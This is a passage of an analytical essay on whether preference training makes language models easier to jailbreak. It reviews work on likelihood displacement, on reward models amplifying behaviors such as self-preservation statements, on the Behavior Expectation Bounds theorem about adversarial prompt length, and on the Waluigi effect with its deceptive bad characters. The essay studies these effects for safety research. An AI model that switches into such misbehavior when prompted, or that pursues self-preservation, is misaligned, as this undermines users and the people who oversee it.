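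In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of chosen responses. They showed that it can happen even when a model is trained with DPO on a single prompt to prefer one single-word answer to another. The prompt gave the model a statement and asked whether it agreed. In Llama-3-8B, training to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and raised the probability of words including "No" and "Never". In OLMo-1B, training to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes".

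Their explanation relies on how a model scores tokens. The model summarizes the text so far in an internal vector and gives higher scores to tokens whose vectors match it better. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the internal vector along the difference between the two token vectors. Because the two words have similar meanings, much of what their vectors share cancels out, and the remaining direction can happen to favor "Yes". The displacement tends to be stronger when the chosen and rejected responses are more similar.

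For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the model's internal vectors. They trained models on sets of 512 preference pairs that differed in score. The probability of the chosen responses fell more on sets with higher scores and rose on the lowest-scoring sets. A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, did not predict which sets caused displacement.

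They then tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe prompts more often. Each model wrote two responses to each unsafe prompt from SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labeled each response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over non-refusals, and a reward model chose between responses with the same label. The models already refused most requests, so both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rate fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

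This failure is serious because the training aimed only to increase refusals, but it can be avoided. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term, which rewards the model for imitating the chosen response, also prevented the drop in refusals but raised them by less. ORPO includes such a term, though Razin and colleagues did not test whether it avoids displacement. Pairs drawn from a range of other models and labeled by people also caused no displacement.

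The experiment shows that preference training can push probability toward a behavior that trainers meant to suppress. It does not directly support the conjecture, because compliance became common on plain requests and the conjecture predicts that it would become rare. A milder shift might go unnoticed if it occurred only on unusual prompts. Lambert notes that displacement may raise the probability of text outside the training data, but that its practical effect is not well known. He gives displacement as a possible reason why methods that keep generating and scoring new responses can do better than DPO. During RLHF, a model that started to comply would generate compliant responses, which the reward model could penalize.

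### Changing the starting point

Since the ideal solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities, a developer can also make bad responses rarer by choosing a safer starting point. In *Mission Impossible*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) argue that the usual starting point is the main reason adversarial prompts keep working. SFT leaves harmful responses possible, and the KL penalty then preserves them.

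They support this with a theorem. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a harmful subject, and a query, which is the wording around it. The adversary may change only the query. A model fails if some query brings the total probability of harmful responses up to a small threshold $p$, at which an adversary would need about $1/p$ attempts. The theorem treats the outcome of training as random and gives a lower limit on the probability that the resulting model can fail:

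$$1-\gamma_s\,(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number $a_\epsilon$ grows with the proportion of possible responses that are harmful and with $\epsilon$, which is how far the adversary can shift the model's output probabilities. The factor $\gamma_s$ measures how heavily training concentrates models in the safest region, relative to an even spread over all possible output distributions.

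The theorem's title, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", overstates the result. If training reliably puts models deep in the safe region, $\gamma_s$ becomes so large that the lower limit drops to zero or below, which makes the theorem vacuous. Whether training does this is the point in dispute. Su and colleagues also assume that the adversary can find the queries that shift the output by $\epsilon$, so the theorem can't help establish how hard they are to find or whether preference optimization changes that.

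Their practical proposal doesn't depend on the theorem. For harmful prompts only, they add an instruction to follow ethical standards before computing the starting model's probabilities. The trained model still sees the original prompt. If $x_s$ is the prompt with the instruction, the ideal solution becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x_s)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

In the three-response example, suppose the instruction changes the starting probabilities from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02. With λ = 1, bad responses end up at 0.3% instead of 1%. The instruction improves safety by adding a constant to the log-odds on that prompt, as a larger reward gap would. Su and colleagues prove that a harmful response disappears if the starting model never gives it when instructed this way. An ordinary language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the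 change should make harmful responses rarer without eliminating them.

They tested the idea by modifying DPO to add an instruction to harmful prompts. Across eleven ways of making harmful requests, including plain ones, the average attack success rate on the HarmBench benchmark was 42.0% with ordinary DPO and 37.0% with the modified version. On a second set of 100 requests, the rates were 28.4% and 20.9%. Several of the methods search for new prompts against each model, so the gain isn't limited to fixed prompts. But these results come from the best of the four instructions they tried, and with the worst, the HarmBench average was 41.9%. Adding the instruction to harmless prompts as well removed most or all of the benefit.

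### When the reward favors the undesired behavior

So far, the good response has always had the higher reward. If people or a reward model mistakenly prefer the bad one, the same formula makes it more common. Suppose the disguised bad response in the three-response example is appealing enough to get a reward of +1. With λ = 1, its probability rises from 5% to 14.5%. Blatantly bad responses still become very rare, so the total probability of a bad response falls from 20% to 14.6%. A developer who tracked only that total would see an improvement, even though the disguised response had become almost three times as common.

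This can happen even when people don't like the bad behavior, as long as it tends to come with something they do like. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this using a harmless stand-in for an undesired behavior, mentioning the word "AI". They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, on prompts containing "can you", it gave either a good answer that mentioned AI or a worse answer that did not. They then ran ordinary preference training. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair.

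In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen answer mentioned AI, compared with 0.12% where only the rejected answer did. After training with either DPO or PPO, a standard RLHF algorithm, the share of answers that mentioned AI rose from 19.4% to 100%. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word itself, since it chose the answer *without* "AI" 79% of the time when two answers had similar content. Human raters' labels showed nearly the same pattern as GPT-4.1's.

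The reward model had still learned to score answers higher when they contained the word "AI". On pairs of answers that differed in little else, those with the word averaged 5.84 and those without it averaged 5.23. By the formula, with λ = 0.1, this gap of 0.61 adds 6.1 to the log-odds, which is enough to raise a behavior's probability from 19.4% to about 99%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine more worrying behaviors, including sexist claims, promotion of particular brands and expressions of a wish for self-preservation. They sampled up to 16 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without training the model further. All nine behaviors became more common. When they removed the link between quality and the word "AI", the amplification disappeared. Even a weak link tripled the rate, from 11% to 33%.

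They built the link deliberately and leave open whether it arises in normal training. Two of their other results make the problem look less artificial. A reward model trained on the biased pairs raised the rate even in models without the built-in link, though by much less, from 10% to 21% in Qwen3-4B and from 11% to 15% in Llama-3.2-3B. Mixing only 5% of such pairs into an ordinary preference dataset produced a reward model that favored the word about as strongly in sampling tests as the first one did. They also cite earlier work in which reward models trained to prefer truthful answers showed political bias.

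Methods for making reward models more robust reduced mentions of AI only when they also reduced the gains from training. Two of the three methods tested held the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%, but the trained models beat the original model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third method, the share reached 100% and the trained model won more than 90% of comparisons. Preference labels record which answer people chose but not why, so a reward model has little basis for separating a behavior from the quality that accompanies it.

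## The theorem linking rarity, distinguishability and prompt length

Wolf and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt makes a model produce an undesired behavior, however rare that behavior was initially. Their formula for a sufficient prompt length depends on how rare the behavior is and how clearly undesired text differs from desired text. Preference optimization could increase this length by making the behavior rarer, but could also reduce it by making undesired text more distinctive. The conjecture is that the reduction can outweigh the increase.

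### Two components

Their framework, Behavior Expectation Bounds, scores every sentence between −1 and +1 for one type of behavior. On a politeness scale, an insult might score −1 and a compliment +1. A model's behavior score after a prompt is the average score of the next sentence it writes. An aligned model scores close to +1 without a prompt, and an adversary looks for a prompt that lowers the score to nearly −1.

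The framework treats the unprompted model $P$ as a mixture of a bad component $P_-$ and a good component $P_+$:

$$P = w\,P_- + (1-w)\,P_+.$$

The mixture behaves as if a weighted coin toss before the first word determined which component generates the whole text. The motivation comes from pretraining on web text, which has many sources, some abusive and some polite. We can describe a model that predicts all of this text as a weighted sum of those sources, and grouping the abusive ones together gives $P_-$.

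The residual weight $w$ is the bad component's share of the unprompted model. It isn't quite the frequency of the behavior in everyday use, because ordinary prompts also affect which component is more likely. The distinguishability $d$ is the average evidence, in nats per sentence, that text from the bad component gives for that component over the good one. (Wolf and colleagues write $w$ as α and $d$ as β.)

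Suppose the bad component writes a rude sentence 90% of the time and the good component 20% of the time. The bad component is then 4.5 times as likely to write a rude sentence, so each rude sentence provides $\ln 4.5$, or about 1.5 nats, of evidence for the bad component. Each polite sentence provides −2.1 nats. The average over sentences from the bad component is $0.9\times1.5-0.1\times2.1$, or about 1.15 nats per sentence. The formal definition requires this average to exceed $d$ no matter how many sentences the bad component has already written.

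The theorem also requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt, with a score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$. Otherwise an adversary's prompt could make the bad component dominant but also make it behave well.

These assumptions exclude some models that do misbehave. The one-percent model described earlier misbehaves in 1% of its replies whatever the prompt, so the probability of ten bad sentences in a row is $0.01^{10}$. If the model contained a component with weight $w$ that always misbehaved, the probability of an unbroken run of bad sentences would be at least $w$, however long the run. But in this model that probability approaches zero as the run gets longer, so $w$ must be zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem guarantees a trigger only if the behavior comes from a component that keeps misbehaving once active, so a nonzero probability of misbehavior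 isn't enough.

### How a prompt changes the odds

A prompt changes the weights of the components because some text is more likely to come from one than the other. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Framework for Analyzing (Mis)-Alignment of Large Language Models*, a plain-language summary, describe the effective prompts as "more typical" of the bad components. If $w(s)$ is the bad component's weight after a prompt $s$, Bayes' rule gives

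$$\frac{w(s)}{1-w(s)}=\frac{w}{1-w}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

To find a prompt that makes the last ratio large, the proof samples $n$ sentences from the bad component. Each sentence adds more than $d$ to the logarithm of the ratio on average, so together they add more than $nd$ on average. At least one such prompt must do at least as well as the average, and it multiplies the odds of the bad component by more than $e^{nd}$.

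With $w$ = 1% and $d$ = 1.5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 4.5:

| Sentences in the prompt | Odds of the bad component | Its weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 1 to 22 | 4% |
| 2 | 1 to 4.9 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 to 1.1 | 48% |
| 4 | 4.1 to 1 | 80% |
| 5 | 18 to 1 | 95% |
| 6 | 82 to 1 | 99% |

The remaining step is to turn these odds into a behavior score. Scores run from −1 to +1, so the good component can raise the model's average score above the bad component's by at most twice its own remaining weight. After $n$ sentences, that weight is at most $e^{-nd}/w$. Requiring the difference to be smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$ gives Theorem 1, by which the following number of sentences is enough to bring the score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$:

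$$n=\frac{\ln\frac{1}{w}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4}{d}.$$

(The argument needs only $\ln 2$ in place of $\ln 4$. The rest is slack in the proof.)

For $w$ = 1%, $d$ = 1.5 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, the formula gives 5.5 sentences, and the odds are then 40 to 1 in favor of the bad component. A trigger, as defined earlier, only has to give the behavior a probability of 50%, which takes about 3.1 sentences if the bad component always misbehaves and the good one never does.

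Rarity gives limited protection because the bound on prompt length grows only with the logarithm of rarity. At $d$ = 1.5, making the bad component ten times rarer adds 1.5 sentences to the bound, and making it a million times rarer adds about nine.

To show that most sufficiently long samples work, Wolf and colleagues also assume a limit on how much the evidence varies between samples. The required length is then the larger of twice the length in Theorem 1 and a number that depends on this variation. With the values they estimated in one experiment ($d$ = 20 and a variance of 50 per sentence), about five sentences sampled from the bad component would work at least 90% of the time.

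### When greater distinguishability outweighs rarity

Suppose training reduces $w$ from 1% to about two in a billion, so that $\ln(1/w)$ rises from 4.6 to 20. The table shows how the bound changes, with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, if $d$ also rises from 1.5. These inputs are illustrative, but the values 1.5, 7.5 and 20 are consistent with estimates from the experiments described below.

| | ln(1/w) | d | Sufficient prompt length |
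|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 sentences |
| After training, d doubles | 20 | 3 | 7.9 sentences |
| After training, break-even | 20 | 4.3 | 5.5 sentences |
| After training, d rises fivefold | 20 | 7.5 | 3.2 sentences |

Making the bad component almost five million times rarer raises the numerator of the formula only from 8.3 to 23.7, a factor of about 2.9. An increase in $d$ by the same factor cancels this benefit, and a larger increase lowers the bound.

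In the example with rude sentences, such an increase would occur if training cut the good component's rate of rudeness from 20% to 0.1% and changed nothing else, leaving $w$ at 1%. A rude sentence would then be 900 times as likely to come from the bad component as from the good one, and $d$ would rise from 1.15 to 5.9. The unprompted model would be rude in 1% of sentences instead of 21%, but the bound would fall from 7.2 sentences to 1.4. A single rude sentence in the prompt would raise the bad component's weight from 1% to 90%, compared with 4% before training, because the good component would almost never write such a sentence.

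This example shows that the conjecture is coherent, but it assumes that training a model's replies also changes how the model responds to what it reads. Preference optimization trains the replies, while the evidence here comes from the prompt, which a user wrote. Training a model to write fewer rude sentences may not change its response to reading one.

The formula also assumes that evidence accumulates at a steady rate. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar odds calculation to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 example answers from personas such as a psychopath or a narcissist, then measured how likely it was to answer the next question the same way. In their best fits, the evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples.

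In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow the evidence per sentence to shrink as the prompt gets longer, as long as the total grows without limit. For instance, if the total after $n$ sentences were $d\sqrt n$, the bound of 5.5 sentences would become 31. The required increase in $d$ would still be 2.9-fold, because the square root applies equally to the model before and after training.

### Aligning prefixes, conversations and best-of-n

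Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to three situations in which developers add protections around a trained model. In each, the prompt that is guaranteed to work gets longer, but the guarantee still holds.

The simplest protection is best-of-n selection, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the best-behaved one. A bad reply gets through only if all $n$ are bad, so the bad component must dominate more completely. This adds $\ln n$ to the numerator of the bound. With 100 replies, the bound rises by 3.1 sentences when $d$ = 1.5 but by only 0.6 when $d$ = 7.5, so generating 100 times as much text adds little protection if undesired text is highly distinguishable. The theorem also assumes a perfect judge of which reply is best.

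An aligning prefix is text that the developer places before every user's prompt, such as an instruction to be helpful and harmless. If it resembles text from the good component, it gives evidence against the bad one, which the adversary has to overcome. For a prefix of $m$ sentences, the extra length is

$$\frac{d'}{d}\,m+\frac{\sigma}{d}\sqrt{\frac{m}{\delta}}+1,$$

where $d'$ is an upper limit on the average evidence per sentence of the prefix, $\sigma^2$ limits how much the evidence varies, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. This result needs stronger assumptions than Theorem 1. One is that the good component is always less likely than the bad one to write any given bad sentence.

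With $d$ = 20, $d'$ = 30, $\sigma^2$ = 50 and $\delta$ = 0.1, a one-sentence prefix adds 3.6 sentences to the bound and a four-sentence prefix adds 9.2. When Wolf and colleagues gave a real model an aligning prefix, the prefix delayed misbehavior by only about one sentence, so the bound seems very loose here.

In a conversation, the model's own replies can also strengthen the good component. If a user opens with a blunt request and the model refuses, the model reads that refusal before writing its next reply, which strengthens the good component. The bound on the total amount of adversarial text therefore grows with the length of the model's replies. By this account, an adversary who puts everything into one long prompt needs less text than one who spreads it over several turns, because the model can't add refusals partway through.

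### The Llama 2 experiments

Wolf and colleagues tested their theory for two behaviors, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They used Meta's open model Llama 2 13B and its chat version, which has had SFT and RLHF. They sampled the adversarial prompts from the fine-tuned copy mentioned earlier, which they had trained on statements showing the undesired behavior so that it could stand in for the bad component.

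Wolf and colleagues estimated $w$ and $d$ by measuring the KL divergence between the stand-in and the original model. If the theory is right, the divergence should begin near $\ln(1/w)$ and fall by about $d$ per sentence as the prompt includes more text from the stand-in, until it approaches zero. A straight line fitted to the early part of the curve gives estimates of both quantities. The researchers sampled 64 continuations of eight tokens at each prompt length and averaged the results over ten prompts. Eight tokens are often less than a sentence, so the estimates are rough.

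For the chat model and disagreeableness, a line fitted the first three sentences, and $\ln(1/w)$ divided by $d$ was about 3, so the bad component should begin to dominate after about three sentences. The researchers sampled 32 replies after each sentence of the prompt and classified them by hand, and the results roughly matched this prediction. Some replies showed the undesired behavior, while in others the model still tried to avoid it.

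This is a real success for the theory. The researchers estimated the crossover from probabilities alone, and the replies changed at about that point.

They then repeated the experiment on the base model:

| | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Separator between statements in the prompt | Line breaks | Markers for the start and end of a user's turn |
| Estimated d | 1 to 2 | About five times larger |
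| Replies after one sentence | Some negative | All positive |
| Remaining replies | Mostly irrelevant | Avoid the undesired behavior |
| Replies sampled after each sentence | 16 | 32 |

The estimated $d$ was about five times larger in the chat model for both behaviors. Wolf and colleagues take this as a hint that RLHF may reduce $w$ while increasing $d$, and it is their main evidence for the conjecture. But judging by the replies, the chat model needed more adversarial text to start misbehaving, even though each sentence appeared to carry more evidence. After one sentence, the base model gave some negative replies, while the chat model still gave only positive ones.

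Wolf and colleagues note that the base model declined more smoothly than the chat model, but not necessarily more slowly. A steeper response can still have a later crossover, as the earlier comparison of shifting and steepening showed.

### From the bound to the conjecture

Wolf and colleagues leave the claim about RLHF that they draw from these measurements as "an open conjecture". The theorem doesn't settle the conjecture, because it gives only an upper limit on the length of each model's shortest trigger.

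The bound and the length of the shortest trigger can move in opposite directions, because the bound depends on the average evidence per sentence, $d$, while an adversary looks for the most effective text. Suppose that nine in ten of the bad component's sentences carry 1 nat of evidence and the tenth carries 6. The average is 1.5 nats, so with $w$ = 1% the bound is 5.5 sentences, but an adversary needs only one of the 6-nat sentences. Now suppose that training leaves $w$ unchanged and makes every sentence carry 2 nats. The bound falls to 4.1 sentences, while the shortest trigger grows from one sentence to three.

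The theorem also measures prompt length in sentences rather than tokens. A long sentence can carry more evidence than a short one, so a prompt with fewer sentences may still contain more text.

Even within the mixture model, a larger $d$ is weak evidence on its own. Sharpening raises $\ln(1/w)$ and $d$ together, so their ratio and the crossover stay nearly the same when $w$ is small. In the first example, doubling the log-odds changes $\ln(1/w)$ from 4.6 to 9.2 and $d$ from 1.5 to 3. But the bound in Theorem 1 falls from 5.5 sentences to 4.3, because the terms for the margin, $\ln(1/\varepsilon)+\ln4$, do not double. The bound can therefore fall because it takes fewer sentences to get from even odds to near certainty, even if the shortest trigger does not change.

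The way the experiment estimated $d$ makes this ambiguity hard to avoid. KL divergence cannot fall below zero. If one model starts 24 nats away from the stand-in, another starts 6 nats away, and both converge to it after three sentences, their divergences must fall by an average of 8 and 2 nats per sentence, respectively. RLHF is supposed to move a model away from undesired text, so we would expect a steeper slope after RLHF if both models converged at similar prompt lengths. The ratio of $\ln(1/w)$ to $d$ would be more informative than $d$ alone.

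A fixed reward gap lowers $w$ but doesn't raise $d$. The gap of 3 used earlier would raise the bound from 5.5 to 7.5 sentences. The conjecture holds only if training also changes something else, such as how the model interprets undesired text in a prompt.

The difference in formatting also complicates the comparison between the Llama models. Using line breaks for the base model was reasonable, because the markers for a user's turn mean nothing to it. But the chat model's response depended heavily on the format. When Wolf and colleagues gave it disagreeable text separated by line breaks, it continued to behave well, whereas the base model misbehaved after a single sentence in that format. In this comparison, the closest to like-for-like in their experiments, the chat model was harder to misalign.

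They used the line-break format to make the chat model resist, so that it could serve as the good component in a separate estimate of $d$. That estimate was about 20 for disagreeableness. The slope measured with the other format was at most about 10, judging from the fivefold difference and the base model's estimate of 1 to 2. Changing the format and the method can therefore change $d$ at least twofold within one model, which makes a fivefold difference between two models less impressive.

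The higher estimate is also hard to reconcile with the chat model's resistance to the line-break prompts. With $d$ = 20 and $\ln(1/w)$ between 18 and 30, the range that Wolf and colleagues report, fewer than two sentences should be enough at $\varepsilon$ = 0.1. The resistance doesn't contradict the theorem, because a fine-tuned copy need not be a component of the original model. But it does mean that a large difference between two models' text is not enough to show that one can pull the other toward misbehavior.

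Greater separation between desired and undesired text might even help a model refuse. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) compared the internal states of a base Qwen-7B model with those of versions trained for safety. In the safety-trained versions, safe and harmful prompts produced states that were further apart, which earlier work associates with greater robustness. This separation differs from $d$, which compares two sources of text, but it is a reason not to assume that a model becomes easier to misalign whenever it distinguishes harmful text more sharply.

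Perez and colleagues found that some undesired behaviors become more common with more RLHF. Wolf and colleagues suggest that their own conjecture may explain this, but the finding seems to concern a different effect. A reward that mistakenly favors a behavior makes it more frequent on ordinary prompts, whereas a shorter trigger doesn't by itself.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) later estimated both quantities from a model's responses to examples. The researchers filled prompts with repeated demonstrations of a behavior and measured how its probability rose. Their formula, like Theorem 1, starts with a prior weight for each type of behavior and multiplies the odds by a fixed factor for each example. The prior corresponds to $w$, and the logarithm of the factor corresponds to $d$, except that it is measured per example instead of per sentence.

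Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B, using harmful requests and questions about undesirable personality traits. The instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but enough examples still brought the behavior back, and they concluded that the model's ability to learn it from examples had not changed. In the theorem's terms, $w$ fell while $d$ stayed about the same, which would make the required prompt longer. This result from a newer model is evidence against the conjecture, though the instruct version had also gone through SFT, and formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about as well.

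Arora and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on artificial text from five known sources, which let them apply SFT and DPO separately. Small amounts of SFT mainly changed the prior weights. DPO also changed the probability the models gave each source's text, lowering it even for the source the training favored. As DPO continued, all the formulas fit less well. Preference optimization may therefore change more than $w$, but these experiments don't establish that it makes $d$ larger.

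## Whether models respond to prompts as a mixture of good and bad components

Theorem 1 assumes that a model responds to its prompt as a mixture of a good and a bad component, whose weights change by Bayes' rule with each new sentence. Researchers often call these weights the model's "belief" about who is speaking.

Part of this assumption is trivially true because, as Wolf and colleagues point out, we can write any distribution over texts as a mixture of two others, one better behaved than the other. The claim that the worse one keeps misbehaving whatever the prompt contains is not trivial. As evidence for such components, they show that Llama models' internal representations of good and bad examples of a behavior form separate clusters. But a model also has to distinguish good text from bad to refuse, so the clusters don't show how it responds to a prompt full of bad text.

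If the assumption is roughly right, preference optimization can change the weight of the bad component before any prompt (the prior, $w$) or the evidence each sentence adds (the rate of updating, $d$). The conjecture holds only if the rate rises enough to outweigh the lower prior.

### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo proposed an informal relative of the conjecture in a 2023 essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*. It holds that training a chatbot to have a desirable property makes the opposite property easier to elicit. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the Nintendo character Luigi. In Nardo's account, a chatbot is a mixture of all the characters that could have produced the conversation so far, including bad characters that are only pretending to be good. The argument has three main premises:

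1. Describing a trait takes a lot of information, but reversing it afterwards takes very little.
2. Training cannot penalize a bad character that behaves well throughout the training.
3. A switch from the good character to the bad one rarely reverses.

Nardo cites patterns in ordinary text to support the claim that reversals are easy. Stories pair heroes with villains who have the opposite traits, and a forum rule against discussing pink elephants gives a reader more reason to expect that users will discuss them later.

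However, even if turning a good character into a bad one takes little extra information, training doesn't make the bad character easier to reach if it also makes that character much less likely. Evidence can be measured in bits, each of which doubles the odds. Suppose that a base model needs 20 bits of prompting to produce a rude assistant: 18 to establish that the text comes from an assistant, and 2 to make the assistant rude. Training that makes a polite assistant the default removes the need for the first 18 bits. If it also divides the odds of rudeness by a million, that adds about 20 bits, for a total of 22. If it divides them by only a thousand, the total is about 12. The premise therefore allows the conjecture to be true but doesn't establish which case is real.

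The saving is also small for simple traits, since a base model can already write rude text when prompted to. And many traits have no single opposite, as the opposite of a helpful assistant might be a malicious one, a lazy one or one that refuses everything.

The claim about hidden bad characters agrees with the formula for the ideal solution. If a good and a bad character always give the same replies in training, they earn the same reward, so the odds between them don't change and the bad character gains no advantage. Suppose a model starts as 90% good, 9% openly bad and 1% secretly bad. If training removes the openly bad part completely, the secretly bad part grows only to about 1.1%.

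A commenter on the essay made this objection, asking what would strengthen deceptive characters *relative to* good ones. Nardo replied by comparing the characters to a population in which the survivors learn to deceive after seeing openly bad characters removed. Another commenter answered that training gradually adjusts a single model, so it has no such population to select from.

One participant suggested a more concrete mechanism, in which a model might contain a circuit that reverses its behavior when some internal value turns negative. If the value is always positive during training, training would not remove the reversal. This participant had found neurons in GPT-2 small that normally take only small negative values but turn positive on certain prompts. In a separate test, a program trained to balance a pole failed when one of its inputs was far from its usual value. But a reply pointed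 out that failing at a task is different from competently doing the opposite.

### Whether a switch to the bad character is permanent

Nardo argued that the switch to a bad character is permanent because a rude reply rules out a character who is always polite, while a polite reply could still come from a rude character who is pretending. Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation would end with the bad character in control and stay that way. Such a state, which a process can enter but not leave, is called absorbing. Nardo cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had turned hostile in widely shared conversations and, according to the essay, never turned friendly again.

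Commenters showed with a small example that the asymmetry doesn't make the switch inevitable. In it, the good character always writes the letter A, the bad one writes A or B with equal probability, and each starts with a weight of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favor of the good character. The chance that a B ever appears is 50%, the bad character's starting weight, no matter how long the text gets. More text reveals which character was there from the start, but it doesn't make the bad one more likely.

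Defenders of the essay replied that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If it reads only the last ten letters, the odds against the bad character can't exceed 1,024 to 1, so each new letter has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being B. A B is more than 99% likely to appear within 10,000 letters. If the bad character then writes only B, the model never returns to the good character.

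The argument then holds for a model with a very short context window. With a window of 100 letters, the odds could reach about $10^{30}$ to 1, and the switch would practically never happen. Current chatbots have windows of many thousands of tokens. Nardo accepted in the discussion that the switch isn't inevitable, partly because a model can get stuck in other states, such as repeating one word forever.

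Commenters also questioned the observation. One noted that Bing sometimes returned to its standard replies after being hostile and needed coaxing to become hostile again. The same commenter got one harmful reply from ChatGPT through role play, but the model went back to normal when asked for more. Others pointed out that many fictional villains reform. Nobody tested any of this systematically, but even a few returns to normal are a problem for the theorem, which requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt.

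### The dispute over the theorem's assumptions

In an online discussion soon after the paper appeared, a critic challenged the theorem itself with a similar counterexample, a model that writes "A" 80% of the time. The other 20% of the time, it writes "C" if it has no prompt and "B" if it has one. Only "C" counts as bad. The model appears to have a bad component with a weight of 20%, yet no prompt can make "C" likely, because any prompt prevents it.

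Another participant pointed out that the theorem requires the bad component to stay bad after every prompt, while the one in the example becomes harmless once the prompt contains any text. The critic had thought the component only had to be bad after at least one prompt, and withdrew the example.

The critic still thought little could be learned from the theorem. If a component always misbehaves, and some text always counts as evidence for it, it isn't surprising that enough of this text makes the model misbehave. According to a third contribution to the discussion, the real weakness is the mixture assumption. A model that ignores its prompt, like the one-percent model described earlier, doesn't satisfy this assumption, and neither does a model that ignores *parts* of its prompt or can switch characters in the middle of a text.

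The first of these failures could greatly lengthen a trigger. If a model gives undesired text in the user's message a tenth of its normal weight as evidence, the prompt has to be ten times longer, and if it gives such text no weight, no prompt is long enough. Chat training may well have some effect of this kind. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) note in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that models learn to interpret text differently depending on whether it is marked as from the developer, the user or the assistant. Much of the user's text in training contains typos, rude words or harmful requests that the model is supposed to answer well, so training would tend to teach the model not to treat the user's text as a guide to its own behavior.

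Switching back to the good component limits how likely misbehavior can become and how long it can last. Suppose the bad component gives way to the good one with probability 20% after every sentence, and the model never switches the other way. Even if a prompt leaves no doubt that the bad component wrote its last sentence, the next sentence has only an 80% chance of being bad. The probability that the bad component is still active after five sentences is about one third. Such a prompt would count as a trigger under the 50% cutoff, but no prompt could produce the near-certain misbehavior described in the theorem.

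Real models could have either property to some degree, so measurements have to settle how well the mixture describes them.

### Restoring a behavior with examples

The formula that Arora and colleagues fitted to their prompts of repeated examples gives the probability $p_n$ of another example of the behavior after the first $n$:

$$p_n=\frac{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn+1}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn+1}}{\rho^+(P^+)^{Kn}+\rho^-(P^-)^{Kn}}.$$

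Here $\rho^+$ is the prior weight of the component that shows the behavior, and $\rho^-$ is the weight of everything else. $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the probabilities that these two give to a typical example. The number $K$, called efficiency in the paper, allows one example to count as more or less than one full update. Each example multiplies the odds of the behavior's component by $(P^+/P^-)^K$, so the counterpart of $d$ is $K\ln(P^+/P^-)$.

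For instance, with $P^+=0.9$, $P^-=0.3$ and $K=1$, each example triples the odds. If the prior is 1%, the two components become equally likely after 4.2 examples. Making the prior 100 times smaller raises the number of examples needed to only 8.4.

The researchers first checked the formula on small models they had trained on text from five artificial sources, where the correct answers were known. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the equal frequency of the sources. Longer examples, which carry more information, gave higher values of $K$. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, the formula predicted the rest with an average relative error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three rival formulas. When the researchers fitted whole curves, a logistic formula did slightly better.

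Fine-tuning these small models on a single source eventually concentrated the prior on that source. The shift was abrupt, and larger models needed more training to reach it. The drop in $P^+$ after DPO, even for the favored source, resembles likelihood displacement. We can't infer from this drop how the rate changed, because the rate depends on the ratio of $P^+$ to $P^-$ and on $K$.

The Bayesian formula had no clear advantage over rival formulas in tests on real models. Arora and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on tasks including reasoning questions, personality questions and harmful requests. The Bayesian formula's average error was 0.163, compared with 0.160 to 0.168 for its rivals, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers write that they "do not claim to have proven that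 LLMs are Bayesian learners". Several smooth curves fit these data about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mixture.

The conclusion that tuning Llama 3.1 8B lowered only the prior rests on the fitted weight of the unsafe component, which still approached 100% in the Instruct version. But given enough examples, that weight would approach 100% at any positive rate, even if tuning had halved or doubled it. In the raw curves, the Instruct version generally learned better from examples than the base version, but not on harmful requests. The comparison is good evidence that the prior fell and that the rate stayed above zero, but much weaker evidence that the rate stayed the same.

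### Intercepts and slopes

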